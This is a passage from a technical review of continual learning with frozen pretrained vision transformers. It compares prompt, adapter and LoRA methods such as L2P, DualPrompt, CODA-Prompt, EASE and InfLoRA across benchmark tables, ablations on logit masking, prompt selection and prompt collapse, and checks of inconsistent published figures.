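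These steps don't reserve prompts for particular tasks. Wang and colleagues found that tasks in Split CIFAR-100 shared nearly all their prompts, so later tasks kept changing prompts that earlier tasks relied on. For more varied sequences, they added an optional training rule that multiplies each prompt's distance by how often earlier tasks picked it, which steers a new task towards less used prompts. With this rule, tasks shared far fewer prompts on 5-datasets, a sequence of five image collections that includes handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers.

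DualPrompt reserves an expert prompt and key for each task, and later tasks do not change them. At test time on ImageNet-R, the nearest key belonged to the right expert prompt for only 55.8% of images, although wrong matches lowered accuracy less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues searched for the best places to insert the prompts and chose the first two blocks for the general prompt and the third to fifth for the expert prompts. In the attention layers, the image's vectors attend to the prompt vectors, which do not lengthen the sequence. On ImageNet-R, this way of inserting prompts reached a final accuracy of 68.13%, compared with 64.99% for L2P's.

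Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *CODA-Prompt*, saw a weakness in the selection step. Picking a prompt is an all-or-nothing choice, so the classification error cannot train the keys, and a separate distance term has to do it. They argued that this costs plasticity. Their method, CODA-Prompt, replaces the choice with a weighted sum of prompt components:

prompt for image x = α₁P₁ + … + α_M P_M, with α_m = cos(q(x) ⊙ A_m, K_m)

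Here q(x) is the query, K_m is the key of component P_m, and A_m is a trained vector that multiplies the query entry by entry (⊙), so that each component can be matched on only the features relevant to it. The standard version has 100 components. In a ten-task sequence, the method trains ten new components on each task, along with their keys and A vectors, and freezes the older ones.

An old image's prompt can still change after the old components are frozen, because each new task adds ten terms to the sum, weighted by how well the image matches the new keys. Smith and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the components, keys and A vectors towards right angles to each other, so that new components should get little weight for old images.

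Smith and colleagues also found that, while training on a new task, the public code of L2P and DualPrompt sets the scores of all old classes to minus infinity, so the training error cannot push those scores down. Neither paper discusses this logit masking step, which Smith and colleagues call "crucial" for the prompt methods. It also helps a network without prompts. When they fine-tuned the whole network on Split CIFAR-100 task by task, its final accuracy was 9.92%, compared with 49.91% when they used the same head set-up as L2P and DualPrompt. In comparisons between a prompt method and a plainly trained head, gains attributed to the prompts may therefore come from the head.

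*Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype (2026)* argues that prompts from other tasks interfere with key matching and that the search takes more computation with every task. It proposes pairing each task's prompt with a prototype instead of using keys.

### Adapter and LoRA methods: EASE and InfLoRA

EASE, the method in *Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024), trains a new adapter in each block for each task and then freezes it. With a bottleneck dimension of 16, this adds about 295,000 weights per task, or 0.3% of the backbone. After ten tasks, EASE runs each image through the network ten times, once with each set of adapters, to get ten feature vectors. It discards the head used for training and classifies by class means in all ten feature spaces.

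EASE estimates the means of old classes in a new adapter's space, because computing them would require old images that are no longer available. It measures the cosine similarity between each old class and each new class in an older adapter's space, where it has means computed from images of both. A softmax turns these similarities into weights that add up to one. Each estimate is the weighted average of the new classes' means in the new space, so the one for cat depends more on lion than on truck.

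By the published formula, though, the weights cannot differ much. Suppose a task brings 20 new classes and the cosines lie between 0 and 1. Even a perfect match to one class and none to the other 19 gives that class a weight of e/(e + 19), or 12.5%, where equal shares would be 5%. All the estimated means therefore sit close to the average of the new classes. EASE limits the harm by giving most of the say to the adapter trained on the class's own task:

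score of a class from task b = (match in adapter b's space) + 0.1 × (sum of the matches in all other adapters' spaces)

In EASE, the main term for an old class never changes, and each later task adds only a small term. Forgetting should therefore come mostly from the added classes.

InfLoRA (Liang and Li, 2024) keeps a single set of features and limits how they can change. A LoRA update turns a weight matrix W into W + AB, which changes the output for an input h by A(Bh). If Bh is zero for the inputs of old tasks, their outputs stay the same whatever values A takes. Before training on a new task, InfLoRA chooses B so that Bh is close to zero for old tasks' inputs, then freezes B and trains only A. The weakness is that as old tasks fill more directions of the input space, fewer directions are left in which a new task can change the outputs.

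Some recent work again shares adapters across tasks. *One Adapter, Many Tasks (2026)* uses one adapter per block for all tasks, transforms the features according to the task, and stores no examples from earlier tasks.

### Split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R in ten tasks

The most direct test of freezing compares a frozen backbone whose ordinary head trains on the tasks in sequence with methods that treat the same backbone more carefully. Wang and colleagues ran this test on Split CIFAR-100 for L2P and later on ImageNet-R for DualPrompt. The class-mean figures come from Janson and colleagues.

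The "peak" columns give the final accuracy plus 0.9 times the forgetting. By the identity for final accuracy, this sum equals the learning accuracy or is somewhat higher. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | CIFAR-100: final | Forgetting | Peak | ImageNet-R: final | Forgetting | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, head trained in sequence | 17.72 | 59.09 | 70.9 | 27.01 | 7.57 | 33.8 |
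| Whole network trained in sequence | 33.61 | 86.87 | 111.8 | 28.87 | 63.80 | 86.3 |
| L2P | 83.83 | 7.63 | 90.7 | 61.57 | 9.73 | 70.3 |
| DualPrompt | 86.51 | 5.16 | 91.2 | 68.13 | 4.68 | 72.3 |
| Class means, nothing trained | 83.70 | – | – | 55.56 | – | – |
| Joint training | 90.85 | – | – | 79.13 | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, freezing the backbone did not prevent forgetting. The sequentially trained head lost 59 points on old tasks and finished 66 points behind a classifier that used class means from the same kind of frozen network. Because the backbone was fixed in both cases, the head must account for nearly all of that difference.

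The head also learned poorly. It ended 73 points behind joint training, with about 53 points due to forgetting and about 20 to weak learning. Its peak of 71% is surprisingly low, since class means reach 83.7% even across all 100 classes. Better training settings would probably have helped this baseline, so the 17.72% shows how badly a frozen system can do but is a poor guide to the accuracy of a carefully trained head.

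L2P reached a peak of about 91%, close to joint training, and then lost 7 points. The peak slightly overstates its performance, since the model has few classes to distinguish during the early tasks. Experience replay, which trains the whole network while mixing in stored old images, peaked at about 97% in the same experiments. Part of that lead comes from a bias towards the newest classes, which raises accuracy on the newest task. Still, L2P probably gave up several points of plasticity.

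On CIFAR-100, L2P scored only 0.13 points higher than class means, a classifier that learns no features. Janson and colleagues found a similar pattern on CORe50, where a model sees 50 objects in one setting after another. Class means scored 83.23% there and L2P 78.33%. Class means also slightly exceeded the 82.15% reported for joint training in the L2P experiments. L2P did better than class means on 5-datasets, with 81.14% against 79.84%, and on ImageNet-R, where it led by six points.

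Plasticity starts to matter on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons and origami. L2P ended 17.6 points behind joint training, with 8.8 points from forgetting and 8.8 from weak learning. DualPrompt ended 11 points behind, with only about 4 from forgetting. Training the whole network on the tasks in sequence led to far better learning than either method, with a peak accuracy of 86%, but the network then forgot most of what it had learned.

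On ImageNet-R, the frozen backbone with a plain head forgot less than L2P (7.57 points against 9.73), but its final accuracy was less than half of L2P's. It had little accuracy to lose, since it never classified much more than a third of the images correctly.

### Checking the published rows

The table has one impossible figure, the peak of 111.8% (33.61 + 0.9 × 86.87) for the whole network trained in sequence on CIFAR-100. A peak is the average of one accuracy per task, so it cannot exceed 100%.

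The row for full training reports a final accuracy of 33.61% and 86.87 points of forgetting, but at that accuracy forgetting can be at most 73.8 points. The row appears in the L2P paper by Wang and colleagues, and both the DualPrompt paper and Janson and colleagues repeat it. The three papers don't give enough information to tell which number is wrong. If the network peaked at about 97%, as the replay methods did, then a final accuracy of 33.61% implies about 70 points of forgetting, while 86.87 points of forgetting implies a final accuracy of about 19%. In the second case, full training would finish only about a point ahead of the frozen backbone with a trained head, instead of the 16 points reported.

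Another row looks like a copying error. In the ImageNet-R comparison by Janson and colleagues, the frozen backbone with a trained head has a final accuracy of 39.49% and forgetting of 42.62 points. The same two numbers appear for this system on 5-datasets, both in their paper and in the L2P paper. Two unrelated benchmarks are very unlikely to match to four digits on both measures. The figures to use are 27.01% accuracy and 7.57 points of forgetting, which Wang and colleagues measured on ImageNet-R in their ablation experiments.

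CODA-Prompt's forgetting measure seems to give lower values as the number of tasks grows, even when forgetting stays very high. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet-R in 5, 10 and 20 tasks, and the final accuracies were 18.74%, 10.12% and 4.75%. These are close to one fifth, one tenth and one twentieth, which is what a network scores when it remembers only its last task, so forgetting should be very high in all three cases. The published values are 41.49, 25.69 and 16.34 points.

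Later comparisons list forgetting on ten-task ImageNet-R as 1.64 points for CODA-Prompt and 9.73 for L2P, but those figures come from different measures of forgetting. Smith and colleagues used the same measure for every method and found that an improved L2P forgot 2.03 points, DualPrompt 1.71 and CODA-Prompt 1.64. CODA-Prompt's main gain was in accuracy, where it ended at 75.45% against DualPrompt's 71.32%. It also trained more parameters, equal to 4.6% of the backbone against DualPrompt's 0.8%, but a version cut down to slightly less than DualPrompt's size still reached 73.93%.

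### Seven benchmarks, and the record up to 2026

In the EASE paper, Zhou and colleagues ran the main methods with the same code base and the same backbone, pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives final accuracies in per cent, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| | CIFAR-100 (20) | CUB-200 (20) | ImageNet-R (40) | ImageNet-A (10) | ObjectNet (20) | OmniBenchmark (10) | VTAB (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
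| Adapter trained in sequence | 49.32 | 52.99 | 40.28 | 41.10 | 35.95 | 50.53 | 45.12 |
| L2P | 79.93 | 56.25 | 59.22 | 41.71 | 52.19 | 64.69 | 77.10 |
| DualPrompt | 81.15 | 66.54 | 55.22 | 41.67 | 49.33 | 65.52 | 81.23 |
| CODA-Prompt | 81.96 | 73.37 | 55.08 | 42.73 | 53.29 | 68.09 | 83.02 |
| SimpleCIL | 81.26 | 86.73 | 54.55 | 48.91 | 53.59 | 73.15 | 84.38 |
| EASE | 85.80 | 86.81 | 70.58 | 55.04 | 57.86 | 74.85 | 93.55 |

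SimpleCIL, which trains nothing, beat all three prompt methods on five of the seven benchmarks. On the bird species of CUB-200, it led the best prompt method by 13 points. EASE beat SimpleCIL on every benchmark, by margins ranging from 0.08 points on CUB-200 to 16 on ImageNet-R. Training one adapter on the tasks in sequence, with a frozen backbone but no protection for old tasks, did worse than SimpleCIL on every benchmark, by 8 to 39 points.

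Zhou and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the settings they used may not have suited every method. The choice of backbone weights also matters. SimpleCIL's final accuracy does not depend on the task split, so every paper should report the same value on ImageNet-R, but Zhou and colleagues report 54.55%, Janson and colleagues 55.56%, and McDonnell and colleagues 61.2%. Only differences in the pretrained weights, image processing, choice of test images or distance measure can explain this spread, which is about as large as the gap between L2P and DualPrompt. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning (2026)* uses ImageNet-1K weights for ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100 but ImageNet-21K weights for CUB-200, and reruns some rival methods on the ImageNet-1K weights to make the comparison fair.

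The joint-training accuracy used as an upper reference also varies between papers. On ImageNet-R, it was 77.13% in the experiments of Smith and colleagues, 79.13% in the DualPrompt experiments, and 86.6% in those of McDonnell and colleagues. CODA-Prompt scored 76.51% with five tasks, within a point of the 77.13% figure but ten points below the 86.6% figure. Whether a method nearly matches joint training therefore depends partly on how well the joint model was trained.

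*Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gathers the results of about twenty methods from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks. The paper's own method, ARCL-ViT, trains part of the backbone: the matrices that compute queries, keys and values in all twelve attention layers, which hold about 21 million weights, or a quarter of the network. After each task it records which parts of the images the network attended to, and during the next task it removes the part of the gradient that would change attention in those places. Selected results for ten tasks follow, with the peak calculated as before.

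| | ImageNet-R: final | Forgetting | Peak | CIFAR-100: final | Forgetting | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfLoRA (2024) | 75.65 | 5.73 | 80.8 | 87.06 | 6.22 | 92.7 |
| EASE (2024) | 76.17 | 7.82 | 83.2 | 87.76 | 5.94 | 93.1 |
| ConvPrompt (2024) | 77.86 | 4.33 | 81.8 | 88.87 | 4.75 | 93.1 |
| VPT-CPG (2025) | 78.63 | 7.18 | 85.1 | 90.63 | 3.98 | 94.2 |
| ARCL-ViT (2026) | 81.17 | 4.84 | 85.5 | 90.87 | 3.92 | 94.4 |
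| Same weights as ARCL-ViT, no protection | 49.43 | 44.31 | 89.3 | 52.85 | 49.24 | 97.2 |

ConvPrompt and VPT-CPG are prompt methods. Five more methods from 2025 scored between 75.9% and 78.1% on ImageNet-R, but the comparison includes no forgetting figures for them.

Frozen-backbone methods have improved a great deal on ImageNet-R since L2P, mostly in how well they learn. VPT-CPG's final accuracy was 17 points higher than L2P's, with peak accuracy nearly 15 points higher and forgetting only 2.5 points lower. Some of the gain also comes from better training settings, since Smith and colleagues raised L2P to 69.29% with another prompt form and a lower, decaying learning rate.

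Compared with the unprotected network on ImageNet-R, the frozen-backbone methods had 4 to 9 points lower peak accuracy but over 35 points less forgetting, a worthwhile tradeoff on ten tasks. ARCL-ViT's peak accuracy was about 4 points lower than the unprotected network's, and it forgot less than most of the frozen-backbone methods, so training a quarter of the backbone did not by itself cause heavy forgetting.

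### Fifty and a hundred tasks

Ten tasks of twenty classes give each prompt or adapter a fair amount of data to learn from. Lu and colleagues also split the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 50 tasks of four classes and 100 tasks of two, and did the same with the 200 classes of DomainNet that have the most images. They compared ARCL-ViT with seven prompt, adapter and LoRA methods.

| | ImageNet-R, 50 tasks: final | Forgetting | ImageNet-R, 100 tasks: final | Forgetting | Peak | DomainNet, 100 tasks: final | Forgetting |
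|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 51.38 | 12.34 | 41.51 | 14.48 | 55.8 | 54.83 | 14.95 |
| InfLoRA | 62.81 | 10.37 | 42.23 | 14.17 | 56.3 | 48.06 | 15.43 |
| OVOR-Deep | 63.25 | 5.23 | 43.02 | 7.30 | 50.2 | 52.09 | 8.66 |
| ConvPrompt | 64.61 | 7.12 | 44.32 | 8.97 | 53.2 | 56.21 | 6.27 |
| EASE | 70.27 | 6.73 | 51.56 | 7.56 | 59.0 | 37.26 | 29.12 |
| CPrompt | 70.75 | 7.44 | 59.90 | 9.52 | 69.3 | 57.60 | 9.42 |
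| VPT-CPG | 73.08 | 12.12 | 64.63 | 12.18 | 76.7 | 60.81 | 27.43 |
| ARCL-ViT | 76.45 | 8.20 | 70.72 | 12.90 | 83.5 | 62.35 | 25.63 |
| Same weights as ARCL-ViT, no protection | 22.57 | 70.01 | 10.65 | 76.04 | 85.9 | 8.87 | 88.65 |

The method that forgot least was never the most accurate. On ImageNet-R split into 100 tasks, the prompt method OVOR-Deep forgot 7.30 points and ended at 43.02% accuracy, while ARCL-ViT forgot 12.90 points and ended at 70.72%. OVOR-Deep kept most of what it learned, but its accuracy peaked at only about 50%. On DomainNet split into 100 tasks, ConvPrompt forgot least, at 6.27 points. ARCL-ViT forgot four times as much, but its final accuracy was six points higher.

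Forgetting and accuracy also fell together when Lu and colleagues changed ARCL-ViT to block the gradient at randomly chosen places instead of the attended ones. On ten-task ImageNet-R, forgetting fell slightly, from 4.84 to 4.22 points, and final accuracy dropped from 81.17% to 73.27%.

Long sequences hurt the frozen-backbone methods mainly by making them learn new tasks less well. When ImageNet-R was split into 100 tasks instead of 10, peak accuracy fell from 83% to 59% for EASE and from 81% to 56% for InfLoRA, but by only two points for ARCL-ViT. A likely reason for EASE's drop is that an adapter trained to separate two classes learns little that helps with the other 198. InfLoRA has less room for each successive update, as expected from its algebra.

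The comparison leaves out SimpleCIL, whose final accuracy is the same for 100 tasks as for ten. Zhou and colleagues measured that accuracy at 54.55% on ImageNet-R with ImageNet-21K weights, which are also the default pretraining for ARCL-ViT. This would beat five of the seven frozen-backbone methods on the 100-task split. One of the five is EASE, which is a class-mean classifier like SimpleCIL but with trained adapters added, so the adapters seem to have lowered accuracy on tasks this small. CPrompt and VPT-CPG would still beat SimpleCIL, by 5 and 10 points.

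These long-sequence results come from a single research group, which used its own implementations of the seven rival methods. It also developed VPT-CPG, the runner-up in all four tests. The group's settings may not have been the best for the other methods, particularly those designed for ten or twenty tasks.

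## Ablation experiments: which trained parts forget

A prompt method with a frozen backbone trains the head, the prompts, and the keys used to select which prompt an image gets. Benchmark scores combine the effects of all three. Ablation experiments separate them by removing or replacing one part and keeping the rest of the system the same.

### The head and logit masking

When Wang and colleagues trained only a head on a frozen backbone, it lost 59 points on the old tasks of Split CIFAR-100. A single training step is enough to see why. The head gives class c the score w_c · g, where g is the image's feature vector and w_c is the weight vector of the class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_c. For each training image, gradient descent then makes the change

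w_c ← w_c + η (y_c − p_c) g

where η is the step size and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. During a later task, y_c is always 0 for an old class, so every image pushes the old class's weights away from the current features, and no image of the old class comes along to push them back. Logit masking leaves the absent classes out of the softmax. Their p_c is then 0, and the training loss no longer moves their weights.

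Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, measured how much this matters on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks with blurred boundaries. Half of the classes each appear in only one task, and 10% of the images from the other half are scattered across all tasks. The model sees each image once and never learns when a task begins or ends. Their system, SinglePrompt, inserts one prompt into each of the first five attention layers and uses the same prompts for every image. It masks all classes that are absent from the current batch of 32 images, which requires no knowledge of tasks. Each row of the table differs from the full system in one respect.

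| Change to SinglePrompt | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.53 | 5.89 |
| No logit masking | 51.81 | 48.19 |
| Ordinary linear head | 82.37 | 10.82 |
| Prompt inserted at the input only | 84.37 | 5.68 |
| Adapter instead of prompts | 84.34 | 9.07 |
| LoRA instead of prompts | 81.25 | 11.45 |

Removing the mask lowered final accuracy by 36 points, while the other changes lowered it by 3 to 6. Learning accuracy, calculated from the identity for final accuracy, was about 92% with the mask and 90% without it, so the unmasked system learned new classes almost as well but forgot far more of them. Its final accuracy and forgetting add up to exactly 100, which may be chance but is a reason for some caution about the forgetting figure.

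The third row concerns the length of the weight vectors. Park and colleagues found that in an ordinary linear head, classes learned early had shorter weight vectors than later ones. The linear head scores a class by multiplying the cosine of the angle between w_c and g by the lengths of both vectors, so a longer w_c can win with a worse match. Suppose an image of an old class has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class's weight vector and 0.6 with a newer class's. If the newer vector is 1.5 times as long, the scores are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.9, and the head picks the newer class. SinglePrompt's head uses only the cosine, so length has no effect. Replacing it with the linear head lowered accuracy by about 5 points and raised forgetting by about 5 points.

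Masking also matters for a head trained alone on a frozen backbone. In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) trained such a head with masking and reached 83.1% on Split CIFAR-100 and 66.0% on ImageNet-R, where Wang and colleagues had reported 17.72% and 27.01%. The two groups' training settings also differed, so masking may not explain the whole gap, but training a head on fixed features clearly need not produce such low scores.

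### What masking leaves unsolved

If old and new classes never compete during training, training does not put their scores on a common scale. On CUB-200, the masked head scored 74.6% and class means on the same backbone scored 85.1%. On OmniBenchmark, the figures were 70.3% and 73.3%. Thede and colleagues found that the masked head was more accurate than class means when choosing only among the classes of one task. Its errors therefore came from confusing classes in different tasks, for example swans in one task and ducks in another. They attribute this to a bias towards the most recent classes.

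Gao, Cen and Chang (2024), in *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, report the opposite bias, with classifiers from old tasks tending to give higher scores than the current task's classifier. Both findings can be right. When training doesn't fix the scale of one task's scores relative to another's, the direction of the bias probably depends on details such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

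Gao and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between training and testing. Each prompt and its classifier are trained only on the current task, but all classifiers compete at test time. Their method, CPrompt, therefore also runs each training image through the old classifiers. If an old classifier's top score comes too close to the current one's, an extra loss term trains the current prompt to flatten the old classifier's scores. To isolate the effect of this step, they gave the system the correct prompt for every test image of Stanford Cars. Final accuracy was 67.78% without the step and 71.14% with it. Adding the step to DualPrompt, which selected prompts as usual, raised accuracy from 57.27% to 61.79%.

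HiDe-Prompt, which also trains separate prompts for each task, stores summary statistics of each class's features. After each task, it samples artificial features from these statistics and retrains the whole head on them. In Thede and colleagues' tests on nine benchmarks, this retraining raised HiDe-Prompt's average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.9%, with gains of 8 points on OmniBenchmark and 10 on Stanford Cars. But it does not help reliably. In a simpler system with a single set of prompts, it raised accuracy on OmniBenchmark and CUB-200 but lowered it by 9 points on Stanford Cars, and the average rose only from 70.5% to 70.6%.

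### Blurred task boundaries

Methods built for clean task boundaries do badly on the blurred stream. Park and colleagues' comparison includes these final accuracies (%) for systems that store no old images. They took all the figures except their own from the paper that introduced MISA, a prompt method designed for such streams.

| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head only | 23.07 | 21.97 | 16.87 |
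| L2P | 41.63 | 35.05 | 19.55 |
| DualPrompt | 56.82 | 48.72 | 29.24 |
| MISA | 80.98 | 74.84 | 43.92 |
| SinglePrompt | 87.53 | 82.87 | 58.88 |

L2P scored 83.83% on CIFAR-100 split into ten clearly separated tasks, about twice its score here. Blurred task boundaries are one possible cause of the gap. Another is that the model sees each image only once. DualPrompt is also at a disadvantage because it needs to know the task during training to update the right expert prompt. The two systems at the bottom of the table mask by batch and don't need a task label.

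Blurring the task boundaries hardly affects SinglePrompt's final accuracy. When Park and colleagues varied the share of classes that appear in only one task from none to all, accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 88.2%.

Giving SinglePrompt a memory of 500 old images to mix into its batches lowered its accuracy from 87.53% to 85.61% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.87% to 74.45% on Tiny ImageNet. This is probably because a few old images in a batch unmask their classes, so the many new images can push those classes' scores down again. With 2,000 stored images, accuracy rose to 88.34% on CIFAR-100 and 81.67% on Tiny ImageNet.

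### How often the right prompt is selected

Later tasks can also do damage by shifting the keys, even if the prompts stay intact.

Park and colleagues trained several prompt methods on CIFAR-100 and counted which prompts each class's test images received. They found no meaningful link in L2P between an image's class and the prompts it received. MISA separated the classes slightly better, but it rarely or never used some of its ten prompts. DualPrompt has one correct expert prompt per task, and it picked that prompt for fewer than half of the images on average. In its developers' test on ImageNet-R, it picked the correct prompt for 55.8% of images.

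ConvPrompt blends prompts instead of picking one. Park and colleagues found that the cosine between each image and its own task's keys was close to zero for every task. This is weaker evidence of failure, since blending could still work if the cosines with other tasks' keys were even lower.

*Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for DualPrompt on CIFAR-100, 79.13%, but it measures something different, the share of test batches assigned to the correct task. Each batch contains eight images from the same task. A task is predicted for each image, and the whole batch is assigned to the most common prediction.

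The two results are consistent. If the system picks the right task for 42% of images and its wrong picks are spread evenly over the other nine tasks, the right task usually gets three or four of the eight votes, and the vote is correct about 79% of the time. In the usual class-incremental setting, the system has no information that eight images belong to the same task, so the single-image figure of under 50% is the relevant one.

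Voting across a batch helps little when the task selector is close to chance. On ImageNet-A with ten tasks, where chance is 10%, DualPrompt picked the right task for 16.34% of single images and 22.25% of batches of 24.

### What better selection is worth

A wrong prompt matters less than one might think. Gao and colleagues changed only the way a plain prompt system chose its prompts on Stanford Cars in ten tasks:

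| Choice of prompt | Right prompt chosen | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One key per task | 19.44 | 61.96 |
| One key per class | 39.83 | 63.66 |
| Right prompt supplied | 100 | 67.50 |

Doubling the rate of correct selection added 1.7 points, and perfect selection added 5.5. Joint training reached 83.96%, so selection errors account for only a quarter of the 22-point gap with joint training.

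Training the classifier to tolerate wrong prompts was more helpful than doubling the rate of correct ones. At each training step, CPrompt draws a prompt at random from those of the current and earlier tasks and trains the current classifier with it, while the earlier prompts stay fixed. In task t, the current prompt is drawn only about once every t steps, so CPrompt also trains it separately with a temporary second classifier. This training raised final accuracy from 61.96% to 65.18% without any change in prompt selection. In a harsher test, Gao and colleagues gave every image of tasks 2 to 10 the prompt of task 1. Accuracy on those tasks was 48.83% without the training on random prompts and 59.75% with it.

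Park and colleagues tested removing learned selection on the blurred CIFAR-100 stream, using a system like MISA with shared prompts in two layers and a pool of ten prompts in each of the next three. Selection by keys ended at 82.12%, random selection at 81.85%, and a single prompt per layer, which has a quarter of the trained parameters, at 82.38%. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.7 and 2.0 points, so the three are indistinguishable. Learned selection did no better than random selection, even though random selection trains all ten prompts on the same mixture of images, which should make them interchangeable.

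Dropping selection also saves computation. SinglePrompt needs no query, so it skips the first pass through the backbone and uses about half as many operations per image as MISA (17.6 billion against 35.7 billion).

### Prompt collapse

Selection may matter so little because the prompts are nearly alike. Thede and colleagues recorded the prompt each test image received and measured its cosine similarity to the average of these prompts, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means every image got the same prompt. Before training, the value was below 30.

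They also produced the queries with a copy of the backbone fine-tuned on all tasks at once, which should make prompt selection much better. For L2P, they also removed selection and gave every image the same prompts.

| | CIFAR-100: final accuracy | Prompt similarity | ImageNet-R: final accuracy | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 85.02 | 96.93 | 68.43 | 92.74 |
| L2P, better queries | 84.92 | 93.18 | 67.46 | 92.21 |
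| L2P, no selection | 86.47 | 100 | 69.36 | 100 |
| DualPrompt | 84.21 | 93.26 | 68.06 | 95.72 |
| DualPrompt, better queries | 84.40 | 91.73 | 67.78 | 95.30 |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.17 | 99.75 | 70.77 | 80.53 |
| CODA-Prompt, better queries | 79.79 | 91.47 | 66.28 | 71.80 |

L2P did slightly better without prompt selection, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on ImageNet-R. Both gains are about as large as the standard deviations across repeated runs, so they suggest only that selection did not help. Deleting 30% of L2P's learned prompts at random lowered accuracy only from 85.02% to 84.71%.

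Better queries made the prompts more diverse but did not raise accuracy, apart from a negligible 0.2 points for DualPrompt on CIFAR-100. CODA-Prompt lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.5 on ImageNet-R. Thede and colleagues attribute the losses to more forgetting. They explain that prompts that fit particular images more closely tend to overfit the latest task and overwrite what suited earlier tasks.

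The similarity measure slightly overstates how complete the collapse is. For prompts of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is the square of the average cosine with their mean. A value of 93 therefore corresponds to an average of about 0.86 between pairs, and CODA-Prompt's 80.53 on ImageNet-R to only 0.65. CODA-Prompt was also the most accurate of the three methods on that benchmark, so greater similarity did not always go with higher accuracy.

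*Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* confirms the collapse in L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt and the newer VQ-Prompt. Adding more prompt components did not fix it.

### A single prompt and the number of trained parameters

If trained prompts end up nearly alike, one prompt should do as well as many. Thede and colleagues tested this with a baseline they call OnlyPrompt. It puts the same one or more trained vectors in front of every image's sequence and trains them together with a masked head on each task in turn. They ran OnlyPrompt and five published methods in the same code on nine benchmarks, most of them split into ten tasks. The trained parameter counts in the table exclude the head.

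| | Trained parameters | Average accuracy over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 46,100 | 65.8 |
| DualPrompt | 253,000 | 64.6 |
| CODA-Prompt (small version) | 150,000 | 66.3 |
| LAE (adapters) | 84,500 | 67.1 |
| HiDe-Prompt (head not retrained) | 384,000 | 69.3 |
| OnlyPrompt (one vector) | 768 | 69.4 |

OnlyPrompt's single prompt, a vector of 768 numbers, matched the best of the published methods and beat the others by 2 to 5 points. But it trailed HiDe-Prompt by 3 points on ImageNet-R and 4 on CUB-200, and it trailed LAE, which combines a fast-changing adapter with a slowly averaged copy, by 8 on Stanford Cars. Thede and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for OnlyPrompt's head and prompt, while the other methods mostly kept their published settings. This may have favoured OnlyPrompt.

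They then varied the number of trained prompt parameters over more than four orders of magnitude. They measured adaptation as the gain in within-task accuracy over a system that trains only the head, and it was weak when there were very few parameters. Forgetting rose fairly steadily as the number grew. Final accuracy stayed high over a wide range in between, from about 190 to 19,000 parameters on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. The number of trained parameters therefore controls the balance between stability and plasticity, which may explain why so many different designs score alike.

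Thede and colleagues write that the published prompt methods fall within this range, but their own parameter counts for L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt are all well above it. L2P roughly fits if one counts only the 25 vectors it inserts for any one image, which total 19,200 parameters.

The best range is also hard to know in advance. Thede and colleagues compared it with each dataset's distance from ImageNet, measured by a standard statistic called FID. DomainNet and ObjectNet are about equally far away (81 and 82), but accuracy began to fall at about 77,000 parameters on ObjectNet and had not clearly fallen at 154,000 on DomainNet.

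SinglePrompt shows a similar trade-off. Using prompts in all twelve attention layers instead of five raised forgetting from 5.89 to 8.33 points and lowered final accuracy from 87.53% to 86.09%.

### How much the prompts forget

Since forgetting grows with the number of trained prompt parameters, the prompts must cause some of it. One way to judge how much is to compare prompt methods with a system that stops training its features after the first task, because most of its measured forgetting comes from added classes. RanPAC is such a system. Le and colleagues reran all of these methods with the same backbone and found the following forgetting, in points:

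| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 4.82 | 4.62 | 8.15 |
| DualPrompt | 5.47 | 5.36 | 8.54 |
| L2P | 6.10 | 7.03 | 11.13 |

DualPrompt's forgetting exceeded RanPAC's by less than one point on each benchmark, but batch voting helped DualPrompt, so the real gap is probably somewhat larger. L2P, whose prompts all remain trainable, forgot 1 to 3 points more than RanPAC. By this comparison, forgetting in the prompts and keys is real but much smaller than the 42 points of forgetting that SinglePrompt's mask prevented.

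Older methods for reducing forgetting also work when only a small set of parameters is trained. Thede and colleagues combined OnlyPrompt with elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Accuracy rose from 73.03% to 75.28% on ImageNet-R, but by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-100 and ObjectNet. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting, somewhat reduced adaptation, and made it feasible to train more parameters.

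### Tuning on the first task or on every task

Training prompts on every task helps only if it gains more accuracy than forgetting loses. First-session methods avoid this forgetting by tuning on the first task only, and several papers had found that they perform as well as methods that train throughout. Thede and colleagues compared the two approaches and reported these final accuracies, in per cent. OnlyPrompt uses five vectors in this comparison.

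| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | DomainNet | ObjectNet | OmniBenchmark | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 80.7 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 85.1 | 35.6 | 93.3 |
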